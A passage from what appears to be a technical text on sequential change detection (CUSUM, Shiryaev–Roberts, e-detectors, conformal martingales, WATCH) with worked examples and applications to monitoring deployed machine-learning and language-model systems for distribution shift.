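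S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t)), starting from S_0 = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when S_t ≥ h, where h is a threshold. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) also derives the formula another way, by adding up the evidence since each possible change point and taking the largest total. The CUSUM therefore also estimates when the change happened, placing it just after S was last at zero.

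Suppose that normal data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the change raises the mean to 1. The log-likelihood ratio is then x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2, which simplifies to x − 0.5. In these invented data the change comes at the sixth observation:

| t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
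| x − 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

With h = 4, the alarm comes at the tenth observation. S was last at zero at the fifth, so the estimated change point is the sixth, which is correct. No observation crosses Shewhart's limit of 3.

The estimated date of the change is often less accurate. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, simulates samples of five measurements whose mean rises by a fifth of a standard deviation at the eleventh sample. No sample crosses the Shewhart limits. The CUSUM raises an alarm at the thirteenth sample but dates the change to the eighth.

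### Average run length and detection delay

Page judged a monitor by its *average run length*, the expected number of observations before a false alarm. In a factory, a short run length means needless stoppages, while a long *detection delay* between a change and the alarm means more scrap.

David Siegmund found approximations for both, which Bourazas gives in slightly different notation. For a shift of δ standard deviations in the mean of Gaussian data, let a = h + 1.166δ. The second term allows for the fact that S usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. Then

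average run length ≈ (eᵃ − a − 1) / (δ²/2)

average delay ≈ (e⁻ᵃ + a − 1) / (δ²/2).

Raising the threshold increases both the average run length before a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a change, so fewer false alarms mean slower detection. For the shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in Xie and colleagues' example, a threshold of 1 gives an average run length of about 190 observations and an average delay of about 90. A threshold of 2 gives about 1,040 and 250, so the alarm after 60 observations in that example was lucky. Raising the threshold is still worthwhile, because the run length grows roughly exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows only in proportion to it.

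A detector with an average run length of 10,000 observations can raise a false alarm much earlier. Xie and colleagues note that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution when the threshold is high. The chance of a false alarm is then about 10% in the first 1,000 observations and about 50% in the first 7,000.

### How fast any detector can be

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved a limit on the worst-case delay of any detector. As the required run length grows, the shortest possible delay approaches

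ln(average run length) / D(f₁‖f₀),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per observation after the change. The CUSUM reaches this limit. A threshold of ln(average run length) is high enough to guarantee the run length, and after the change S climbs towards it by about D per observation.

For a Gaussian shift, D is δ²/2. The table compares Lorden's formula with Siegmund's more accurate approximation at an average run length of 10,000.

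| Shift, in standard deviations | D | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay by Siegmund's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,842 | 605 |

Lorden's formula gives about three times the actual delay for the smallest shift, because it is accurate only when the run length is very long. A threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.2, is always safe, but it is much higher than necessary for a weak signal, because S then moves so slowly that false alarms are rare even at a low threshold. Siegmund's approximation gives a run length of roughly eʰ/D for small shifts, so a threshold of 3.9 is enough when D is 0.005.

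Adding up the evidence lets the CUSUM catch a shift of one standard deviation in 15 observations on average, whereas a one-sided Shewhart chart with the same run length of 10,000 would take about 300.

Lorden's result left open whether another method might be faster at ordinary run lengths. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, recounts that George Moustakides settled this in 1986 by proving that, for any run length, no detector with the same run length has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that the designer knows both f₀ and f₁. The worst case covers every possible change point and every possible history before it. For the CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves S at zero when the change comes, because S then has the furthest to climb.

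### Using a guess about when the change will come

Albert Shiryaev took a different approach in the early 1960s, treating the change point as random. Suppose that each new observation has a probability ρ of starting the new regime if it has not started already. The monitor can then keep track of the probability p that the change has happened. Before each observation, p rises to q = p + (1 − p)ρ. The monitor then applies Bayes' rule, with L = f₁(x)/f₀(x):

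new p = qL / (qL + 1 − q).

It raises an alarm when p passes a threshold. Shiryaev proved that this rule has the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. With a threshold of 0.99, at most 1% of alarms are false, which is easier to interpret than a run length.

That guarantee depends on the guess ρ. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that evidence effectively builds up at D + |ln(1 − ρ)| per observation. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, D is 0.005, while a ρ of 0.01 contributes about 0.01. Two-thirds of the apparent evidence would then come from the guess, so the monitor would raise an alarm mostly because time had passed.

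The *Shiryaev–Roberts statistic* avoids the guess. It comes from rescaling Shiryaev's rule and letting ρ shrink to zero:

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t), starting from R_0 = 0.

R adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change points, whereas the CUSUM uses only the most likely one. The threshold for R is also easy to choose. In normal conditions the likelihood ratio averages 1, so R grows by an average of 1 per observation, and its average value at the alarm equals the average run length. Raising the alarm when R ≥ 10,000 therefore gives an average run length of at least 10,000. The e-detectors in the next section extend this argument to data without a known distribution.

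In a comparison reported in *Beyond boundaries*, the CUSUM detected early changes faster than Shiryaev–Roberts but was slower for late ones. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) describes the setting Shiryaev had in mind, in which the change comes in the distant future, after many false alarms. This setting resembles that of a deployed system whose operators restart the monitor after each false alarm.

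The best method also depends on what might cause the change. In 1985, Moshe Pollak proposed averaging the delay over only those cases with no earlier false alarm, still assuming the worst change point. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain how this differs from Lorden's measure by imagining an adversary who chooses when the change happens. Under Lorden's measure, the adversary can see the data and wait for the worst moment, which Pollak's measure does not allow. Lorden's measure therefore suits changes made by an attacker who can read the monitor's inputs, while Pollak's suits changes such as a part wearing out.

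For four decades, exact solutions to Pollak's problem existed only in special cases. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) solved it for every finite run length, again for independent data with known distributions. The near-optimal rules resemble Shiryaev–Roberts, but their threshold and the amount they add at each step can vary over time. For one model with yes-or-no data, Tajer proved that the optimum beats every rule in the usual Shiryaev–Roberts family with a fixed threshold.

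### When the new regime is unknown

Designers often know what normal data look like but not what a change will look like, and guessing wrong can make detection much slower. By Siegmund's approximation, a CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation, with an average of 10,000 observations before a false alarm, takes about 2,800 observations to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. One designed for the smaller shift takes 605. Designing for too small a shift adds less delay, since the CUSUM designed for the smaller shift detects the larger one in about 42 observations instead of 15.

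The *generalised likelihood ratio* estimates the new distribution instead of relying on a guess. For each possible change point, the monitor finds the new distribution that best fits the data since then and computes the evidence for it. It raises an alarm if the largest result passes the threshold. For a shift in a Gaussian mean, the best-fitting new mean is the average of the data since the possible change point. If the last m observations average x̄, the evidence is m × x̄²/2. Four observations averaging 1.5 and 400 averaging 0.15 both score 4.5, so one monitor can catch both a large sudden shift and a small lasting one.

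Lorden proved that for a broad class of distributions this method is asymptotically as fast as a CUSUM designed for the true change. But it needs more computation, because it generally has no simple update like Page's and the number of possible change points grows with every observation. Engineers usually limit the search to a recent window, which must be long enough for weak evidence to build up. A related method averages the likelihood ratio over many possible new regimes instead of choosing the best-fitting one. Both methods require the designer to choose a family of possible changes, and they may respond poorly to changes outside it. For example, a monitor that searches only for a new mean may respond poorly to a change in how measurements depend on each other.

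### Bayesian online change-point detection

An alarm is a yes-or-no answer, but a learning system also needs to know how much of its old data to keep. *Bayesian online change-point detection* estimates this directly. Adams and MacKay introduced it in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007), and Fearnhead and Liu developed a similar method independently. The method keeps a probability for every possible *run length* r, here meaning the number of observations since the last change. (This is unrelated to the average run length of a monitor.)

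After each observation, every run either continues or ends. The probability that it ends is the *hazard rate* H. If changes are equally likely at any time and come every λ observations on average, H is 1/λ. The update is

probability of r + 1 ∝ (old probability of r) × (probability of x given that run's data) × (1 − H)

probability of 0 ∝ the sum, over all r, of the same product with H in place of 1 − H.

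The method then rescales the results to add up to 1. Runs that predict the data well gain probability, and the others lose it.

This would have helped the agent in the previous section, whose model had state A leading to B nine times in ten and to C otherwise, and which discarded that model after three Cs in a row. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 in 1,000, and consider only two explanations: no change, or a new regime that began with the first C. The old model gives three Cs a probability of 0.1³, or 0.001. A new model that starts with B and C equally likely and updates after each C gives them 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 0.25. The Cs are therefore 250 times as likely under the new regime, but that regime started with odds of only 1 to 1,000, so its probability is now about 20%.

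The agent can weight the two models accordingly. It would still see about a 76% chance that A leads to B, so it would keep visiting A and collecting evidence. A fourth C would raise the probability of a new regime to 67%, while a B would lower it to 5%.

The method has practical limits. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) explains that each observation adds another possible run length to store, although Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely ones. The designer also has to choose a hazard rate, and one that is too high makes the system discard good data. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) points out that the method assumes the observations within each regime are independent and follow the same distribution.

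### Dependent data and language-model streams

The independence assumption often fails in deployed systems. Xie observes that users of a language model choose their next prompt in response to earlier answers, and that feedback and tool outputs also affect later interactions. One odd exchange can therefore lead to several more even if the regime has not changed.

A CUSUM that treats these exchanges as independent counts the same evidence more than once. Bourazas gives an example with an intended run length of 200. If each observation carries over half of the previous one's deviation from the mean, the actual run length is 38. If it carries over half with the opposite sign, the run length is 743, and the monitor is less sensitive than intended. The usual remedy is to predict each observation from the previous ones and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors. More generally, a monitor can compute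 the likelihood ratio of each observation given everything before it, but the designer then needs a good model of the dependence. Xie and colleagues report that Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's limit to this case under certain conditions.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) shows how far a language-model stream can depart from the theory. The task was to detect where a model's answer starts to contain made-up claims. The test data were 2,700 answers, including 943 in which people had marked hallucinated passages. Itkin described each token (a word or part of a word) with 33 measurements, such as the probability the model assigned to it, and estimated D at 3.5 from a Gaussian model of these measurements. With an average run length of 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a delay of ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens.

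An ordinary CUSUM that used the same Gaussian model took about 41 tokens to detect a hallucination. A CUSUM that used scores from a neural network trained to score the tokens took 11.5 tokens but caught only 24% of the hallucinations. When Itkin counted the delay for each missed hallucination to the end of the answer, all the trained detectors had average delays between 56 and 66 tokens.

Most of the gap came from the scores, which Itkin calculated supplied only 0.78 units of usable evidence per token instead of 3.5. Neither of the two formulas for predicting the delay from that rate was accurate for this stream. The formula for independent scores predicts 5.9 tokens, but the scores of neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94. The standard correction for dependence predicts about 126 tokens, more than ten times the actual delay. It assumes that detection takes much longer than the correlation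 lasts, which was about 22 tokens here.

The figure of 1.3 tokens is also uncertain because it relies on the Gaussian model, which performed badly as a detector. A method that did not use that model gave 1.6 tokens, but it did not allow for dependence either.

An average run length of 100 tokens would also be too short for most uses. The answers were about 120 tokens long, so if the time to a false alarm were exponentially distributed, the monitor would interrupt about 70% of sound answers. To interrupt only 1% of them, it would need an average run length of about 12,000 tokens.

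*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the CUSUM on the steps of a model's written reasoning to detect when the model moves from an uncertain phase to a confident one. The same caution applies, since each step builds on the ones before it.

### Gradual drift and a wrong baseline

The CUSUM's formula assumes that the whole change happens at once. Suppose instead that the mean rises steadily from 0 by one standard deviation over 1,000 observations. A CUSUM designed for the full shift adds x − 0.5 for each observation x, measured in standard deviations, and this is negative on average until the mean passes 0.5. The first 500 observations therefore tend to count as evidence of normal conditions, though chance may still cause an alarm. A CUSUM designed for smaller shifts would respond sooner, but it too would have little evidence early in the drift, because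 the evidence per observation is proportional to the square of the shift. A tenth of the final shift provides a hundredth of the evidence.

An error in the baseline has the same effect as a small real shift. Suppose the true mean of normal data is a tenth of a standard deviation higher than the designer believes. A CUSUM designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation, with an intended run length of 10,000, will have an actual run length of about 2,800. If the error is a quarter of a standard deviation, the run length falls to about 520. An error of about a tenth of a standard deviation is typical when the mean is estimated from 100 independent observations. An error in the other direction makes false alarms rarer and real changes harder to detect.

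Updating the baseline from recent data would correct such errors, but it would also hide gradual drift. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found that, in simulated groups of language-model agents, a fixed baseline flagged legitimate learning, while a moving one adapted to a slow attack instead of flagging it.

### Many monitors at once

A company may run a separate monitor for each model, customer group or type of error. Their false-alarm rates add up. If 100 independent monitors each have an average run length of 10,000 checks before a false alarm, together they raise one about every 100 rounds of checks.

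*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 language-model services from 10 providers, run for more than four months to find changes that the providers had not announced. The checks flagged 37 suspected changes. If each service had its own monitor with an average run length of 10,000 hourly checks, or about 14 months, the 189 monitors would raise about 55 false alarms in four months, more than the 37 suspected changes. The study's rule instead flagged a difference only if it was large both in absolute terms and compared with that service's usual variation. The false-alarm rate of that rule is unknown.

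Reducing the expected number of false alarms in the four months to one would require a run length of about 550,000 checks for each monitor. By Siegmund's approximation, this would increase the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 15 observations to 23. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the delay would increase from 605 observations (25 days of hourly checks) to almost 1,400 (58 days).

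The researchers had no independent record of which suspected changes were real. They asked providers about them, and two, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details. Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

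## Alarms that hold without a model of the data

The CUSUM needs the probability of each observation before and after a change. A clinic can estimate these probabilities for a yes-or-no recall decision, but it would struggle to do so for a doctor's note or for the mammogram behind the decision, which has millions of pixels. The probability a language model assigns to a note is not the probability that this particular clinic would write it. A bad model also hurts detection, as Itkin found when a Gaussian model performed badly at detecting hallucinations.

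Engineers therefore often reduce each observation to a single score. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) gives the example of a classifier's confidence in its answer. But the score's distribution is usually unknown too, so engineers can't calculate the threshold that gives the intended average run length. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a score aimed at one expected shift may miss all the others, while a broad score responds to many shifts but slowly.

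### Betting that something has changed

Statisticians can control false alarms without a model of the data by treating detection as betting. A bettor starts with $1 and bets on each observation, on terms that are fair as long as nothing has changed. No strategy makes a profit on average under fair terms, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

One of Zhou and colleagues' tests uses restaurant reviews. Before the change 52% of the reviews mention the restaurant's ambiance, and afterwards 88% do. Suppose the bettor knows the first figure and suspects a rise. The return r is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48 when a review mentions ambiance and −0.52 when it does not. Each bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + λr, where λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, a mention multiplies the wealth by 1.24 and any other review multiplies it by 0.74. The average multiplier is

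0.52 × 1.24 + 0.48 × 0.74 = 1

in normal conditions, and 1.18 after the change.

The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) relies here on Jean Ville's 1939 inequality, which states that the chance of ever reaching 1/α in a fair game is at most α. An alarm set at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely. This guarantee is *anytime-valid*, meaning it holds however often people check the data and whenever they stop.

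The likelihood ratio is also a bet of this kind. It multiplies the wealth by 0.88/0.52, or 1.69, for a mention and by 0.12/0.48, or 0.25, for any other review. If both rates are known, this bet grows fastest, typically reaching $100 about 16 reviews after the change, compared with about 30 for the bet with λ = 0.5. A poor guess about the new regime therefore delays the alarm but does not make false alarms more likely, as long as the average for normal conditions is right.

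### A new stake at every step

A single bettor is slow to detect a change that comes late. In normal conditions, average wealth stays at $1 only because a few lucky runs grow very large, while typical wealth shrinks, by about 3% per review in the example. After 1,000 normal reviews, the typical bettor has less than a trillionth of a cent and, once the change comes, needs about 240 reviews to reach $100 instead of 30.

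Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new game with a fresh dollar at every observation. Let M be the total wealth in all the games. Since one dollar goes in per observation and every game is fair, the average total cannot exceed the average amount put in. Shin and colleagues turn this property into a definition. An *e-detector* is any running total M that is never negative and that satisfies, while nothing has changed,

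average of M at time τ ≤ average of τ

for every rule τ that decides when to stop using only the data so far.

The limit on false alarms follows in one line. Let N be the time of the alarm, when M first reaches 1/α. Then

1/α ≤ average of M at time N ≤ average of N,

so the average run length is at least 1/α.

If all the games use the same bets, a computer does not have to track them separately. It can update the total with

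M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λr_t), starting from M_0 = 0.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts formula with a bet in place of the likelihood ratio. Suppose that every bet wins 50%, so that λr_t = 0.5:

| t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.5 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 12.2 | 19.8 | 31.2 | 48.3 | 73.9 | 112.3 |

With a threshold of 100, the alarm comes at the ninth step. A single dollar would need twelve such wins to reach 100. If the returns are all zero, M equals the number of observations and reaches 100 at the hundredth, so it matters whether M rose steeply or slowly to the threshold.

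*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that its e-detectors also limit the chance of an early false alarm, which a long average run length alone does not do. If the guaranteed average run length is 10,000 observations, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 is at most 10%. To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, a designer can divide a single dollar among all the future games. Shin and colleagues note that the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

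Shin and colleagues tried their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results. They assumed only that no game's margin exceeded 80 points and that the average margin in the old regime was −1 or worse. The margins could follow any distribution, even one that changed from season to season. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

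### Betting on ranks

The Cavaliers' detector still needed a limit on the old average, and the restaurant bettor had to know the 52% figure. *Conformal test martingales* need neither, because the bets are on ranks. In mathematics, a martingale is a bettor's wealth in a fair game. The method assumes that normal data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the same observations is equally likely. Independent observations from one distribution satisfy this.

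The monitor scores each observation for strangeness, for example by the size of the model's error. The *conformal p-value* is the fraction of all scores so far that are at least as high as the newest one, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank, so the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data.

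*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the method as gambling against that even spread. A simple bet multiplies the wealth by

1 + ε(p − 0.5).

With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6, so the bettor profits if strange observations become common.

The standard version begins with one stake, so, like the single bettor, it is slow to detect late changes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that its detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. In one of their examples the delay is at least about 9% of that time, so a change after 100,000 observations would typically go unnoticed for at least 9,000 more. They restart the bets at every observation, so that the delay grows only logarithmically. In a simulated shift of 1.2 standard deviations, restarting made detection about 350 times faster when the shift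 came at the latest times they tried.

Early changes are also hard to detect because the new observations join the pool that the monitor uses for ranking, and so come to look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* calls this *test-time contamination*. Suppose a monitor has seen 20 normal observations when a change raises every score above all the old ones. The first new p-value is below 0.05. After 180 more observations, the p-values average about 0.45, close to the normal average of 0.5, so the bettor can win almost nothing more.

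Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that a method that makes no assumptions about the distributions and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm cannot be guaranteed to detect every change that comes at a fixed early time. Waiting longer after the change does not help, because it supplies no more data from the old regime. Operators can reduce this problem by collecting data from normal operation before they start to monitor.

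Using ranks also limits what a monitor may learn. Suppose it scores a picture 1 if it differs from every earlier picture and 0 otherwise. The newest picture then scores 1 and the earlier ones score 0, so the newest always looks strange, even when nothing has changed. Standard conformal bettors therefore use a fixed score and base their bets only on past p-values. According to *Betting on Moments* (2026), a martingale that uses the full data and is fair for all exchangeable data would almost surely never change, so it could not detect anything.

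### What counts as normal after adaptation

With an ordinary conformal martingale, any lasting departure from exchangeability is a reason for alarm. This is too strict for a system that has already adapted to some of the changes around it. Updating the baseline is also risky because it can adapt to a slow attack, as Helm and colleagues found. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the old data as the baseline but changes how much each old case counts.

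Suppose a model predicts the risk of sepsis. Half of the patients in the baseline are young and half are old, and the model's errors are always smaller for the young. Then the share of young patients at the hospital rises to 90%. The model works as well as before for each group, and better on average. But small errors are now more common than in the baseline, so the p-values average 0.7 instead of 0.5. A bettor with ε = 1 gains 20% per patient on average and soon raises a needless alarm.

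WATCH corrects for this by weighting each past case by how common its kind is now relative to before. This *density ratio* is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for young patients and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for old patients. The weighted p-values average 0.5 again, and the bettor has no advantage. Because the weights depend only on the inputs, they cannot mask a change in the relation between input and output, as an updated baseline can.

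In practice the density ratio is unknown. WATCH estimates it by training a classifier to tell recent inputs from old ones. A second, unweighted martingale monitors the inputs alone, and the weighting starts when that martingale passes a threshold. Prinster and colleagues also use the two monitors together to diagnose the shift:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Covariate shift that WATCH can correct for |
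| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct for |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

This rule can mislead when the inputs and the relation change together. COVID-19 changed both the mix of hospital patients and the meaning of a fever. Both monitors could then raise an alarm, and someone reading the table would conclude that only the inputs had changed.

WATCH also defines a tolerable shift narrowly, as one under which its weighted prediction intervals still contain the true value at a set rate, such as 90%. If patients who are hard to predict, but well represented in the baseline, became more common, the model's average error would rise and the intervals would widen, but WATCH might raise no alarm. It can also raise an alarm because the intervals contain the true value too often. Which shifts WATCH tolerates depends on the classifier it uses to separate old inputs from new.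 In one simulation, it raised an alarm with logistic regression, which could not separate them, but adapted to the same shift with a neural network.

In experiments, the weighting prevented needless alarms. On data from a US survey of medical spending, Prinster and colleagues created a shift that left the intervals' accuracy at or above the 90% target. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. They also brightened some of the pictures in an image test. The ordinary martingale responded quickly to the mildest brightening, while WATCH raised an alarm only at the most severe level, with 70% of the pictures altered.

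For concept shifts, three methods were compared on their average detection delay, each with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. One was an earlier risk test, which tracks how often the intervals miss the true value.

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Test of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

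WATCH was at least three times as fast as the test of risk. The ordinary martingale, which also bets on ranks, was just as fast, so the speed came from betting on ranks. The lead mostly disappeared when the researchers instead required an average run length of 20,000, with delays of 102, 156 and 143 observations for WATCH and 111, 154 and 193 for the test of risk. All these methods need the true outcomes, which a hospital may learn late or not at all.

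### Learning what to bet on

WATCH adapts its idea of normal, but its strangeness score stays fixed. Zhou and colleagues' method instead keeps learning what the change might be. Before each observation, the bettor chooses a function f that should be high after the change and low before it. The return is

r_t = f(X_t) − the average of f over the calibration set,

where X_t is the new observation and the *calibration set* is a sample of m observations from normal conditions. The bettor may use all the past observations to choose f, but may not look at the calibration set. In normal conditions the newest observation and the calibration set are then equally new to f, and should score about the same on average.

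To choose f, the bettor estimates the most likely change point in the data so far and trains a classifier to distinguish the observations before it from those after it. It uses the classifier's output as f. Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of representing the observations for the classifier. One uses *embeddings*, lists of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a text or image. Another uses concepts, in the form of yes-or-no questions such as whether a review mentions the ambiance. To produce these questions, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes key phrases for each observation, and other software groups the phrases and finds the groups whose frequency has changed most. The language model then turns those groups into questions and answers them for each observation. An ensemble averages the wealth of the embedding and concept bettors, which is valid because the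 average of two e-detectors is also an e-detector.

The concept bettor was the fastest on the restaurant reviews, except for a monitor that knew the true direction of the shift, which was only slightly faster. A fixed monitor whose designers had described the shift in words was surprisingly slow, apparently because the embedding of a description is a poor guide to how real reviews change. In two tests with photographs of birds, where yellow bills or white crowns became more common, the ensemble was the fastest, followed by the concept bettor.

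The most realistic test used an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor updated the scribe's model for rheumatology in February 2026 without disclosing the details. Zhou and colleagues collected 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after, and recorded how clinicians edited each draft. Every adaptive bettor detected the update substantially faster than the fixed monitors. This time the embedding bettor and the ensemble were faster than the concept bettor, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts.

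The concept bettor was still the most useful to the hospital's AI team because it let them see why the alarm had been raised. In one stream, the share of notes from which clinicians removed unnecessary content fell from 91% to 68%. Rheumatologists had also reported that the new drafts were better organised and contained less unneeded material. So the alarm marked an improvement, which the team could not have learned from the wealth or its rate of growth.

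The test was easier than live monitoring in some respects. The researchers drew notes at random from the two periods, so each stream changed abruptly and lacked the notes' natural order. They measured delay as the number of new notes before an alarm or the end of the stream, up to a maximum of 150. This understates the delay when a monitor missed the change.

### How far a small calibration set can be trusted

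Zhou and colleagues call their method an *asymptotic e-detector* because the calibration set gives only an estimate of the normal average. They prove that its average run length is at least 1/α in the limit as the calibration set grows, if the observations are independent and the bettor chooses from a limited class of functions. The proof gives no bound for a calibration set of any particular size.

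They therefore tested sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 on simulated data with no change. The average run length exceeded the target in every case except a set of 10 with a target of 10,000. With a set of 30 and a target of 300, false alarms came at about the same times as in a game with the exact average. They did not run the concept bettor on streams without a change, but argued that the limit on false alarms applies to it too, because it differs only in how it chooses its features.

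But these results combine many calibration sets, and a hospital usually has only one. In a random sample of 30 reviews, the share that mentions ambiance typically misses the true 52% by about 9 percentage points. If the sample gives 43%, a bettor who keeps betting on ambiance with λ = 0.5 would typically gain about 1.4% per normal review instead of losing 3%, so false alarms would be much more frequent than intended. A sample that erred in the other direction would make false alarms rarer, so the average run length over many samples can be long even when some samples give short runs. A calibration set of 30 may therefore be too small when the intended run length is long.

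A frozen baseline causes the same problem for ranks. If its scores are unusually low by chance, every later observation looks a little strange, and the p-values are no longer independent. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that WATCH fixes its baseline once the weighting starts, so its guarantee holds strictly only if the baseline matches the true distribution. Drawing a new baseline for each observation would also restore the guarantee, but would need far more data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a frozen set of 500 harmless scores to monitor classifiers that screen for unsafe content. The paper describes its limit on false alarms as nominal and checks it only by experiment, over the periods tested.

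### When the order of the data matters

Shin and colleagues' general definition requires only that each bet be fair given everything that came before, so the data need not be independent. But ranks and calibration sets make the bets fair only if the observations are exchangeable or independent. If each doctor at a clinic writes ten notes in a row, a bettor who notices the current doctor's style can predict the next few notes and make a profit, even though nothing has changed.

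A guarantee can fail when new observations depend on the order of past ones. The first four versions of *WATCH* claimed that its weighted p-values were independent for any distribution, given the right weights. The fifth version gives a counterexample with three yes-or-no observations. The first two are random. The third copies the second if the first two differ, and is random otherwise. Each p-value is uniformly distributed on its own, but the second p-value gives information about the order of the first two observations, and so about the third observation. A bettor who uses this information gains 8.3% on average on the third bet, even though the null hypothesis is true. The corrected theorem requires that each new observation depend only on which values came before, not on their order. Independent data meet this condition, so the correction does not affect the covariate-shift test or the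 experiments.

A system that learns after every observation may well violate it, because the order of its training data usually affects what it learns and therefore its errors. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines forecasting systems that adapt during use and monitor their own scores. Dependence among the forecast errors can carry over to the scores, and adaptation can amplify it. The system's own updates could therefore cause false alarms.

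The concept bettor adds one more source of change, the language model that answers its questions. If the provider replaces that model without notice, the answers for new notes may shift while the stored answers for the calibration set stay the same. The monitor would then raise an alarm about the notes even though only the language model had changed.

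## Monitoring whether a change does harm

The monitors in San Francisco raised an alarm after the vendor improved the AI scribe. They compared new notes with old ones but did not measure how well the scribe worked. Someone deciding whether to retrain or withdraw a model needs to know its *risk*, its expected loss on the data it currently receives. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. A *harmful shift* is a change that raises the risk above an agreed tolerance.

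### Testing the inputs

Inputs arrive continuously, but correct answers often arrive late or never, so many monitors test only whether a recent window of inputs could have come from the same distribution as the baseline.

One such test, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), relies on a kernel, a function that gives any two inputs a similarity between 0 and 1. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The test then computes

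MMD² = average similarity within the baseline + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If the baseline is 0 and 1, the window is 2 and 3, and σ is 1, the similarity is 0.37 within each pair and averages 0.10 between the pairs, so MMD² is 0.53. For two large samples from the same distribution, it would be close to zero. To check whether a value is too large to be chance, the tester pools the data, splits them at random many times and counts how often a split gives a value at least as large.

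Another test trains a *domain classifier* on half of the data to tell baseline inputs from window inputs, then tests it on the other half. If the classifier does better than guessing, the inputs have changed. A person can also examine the inputs that it most confidently assigns to the window.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such tests on small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class. The best method overall compared the probabilities that the deployed model gave to each class before and after the shift. The table shows how often three of the methods detected a shift for different numbers of new pictures.

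| Method | 10 pictures | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed pictures | 20% | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Some of the detected shifts did no harm. In one experiment, the baseline showed objects photographed from one side and the window showed the same objects from the other side. The tests detected the difference, but the model was just as accurate. The tests also found a shift between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, although the two sets are supposed to be alike. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which did no harm either.

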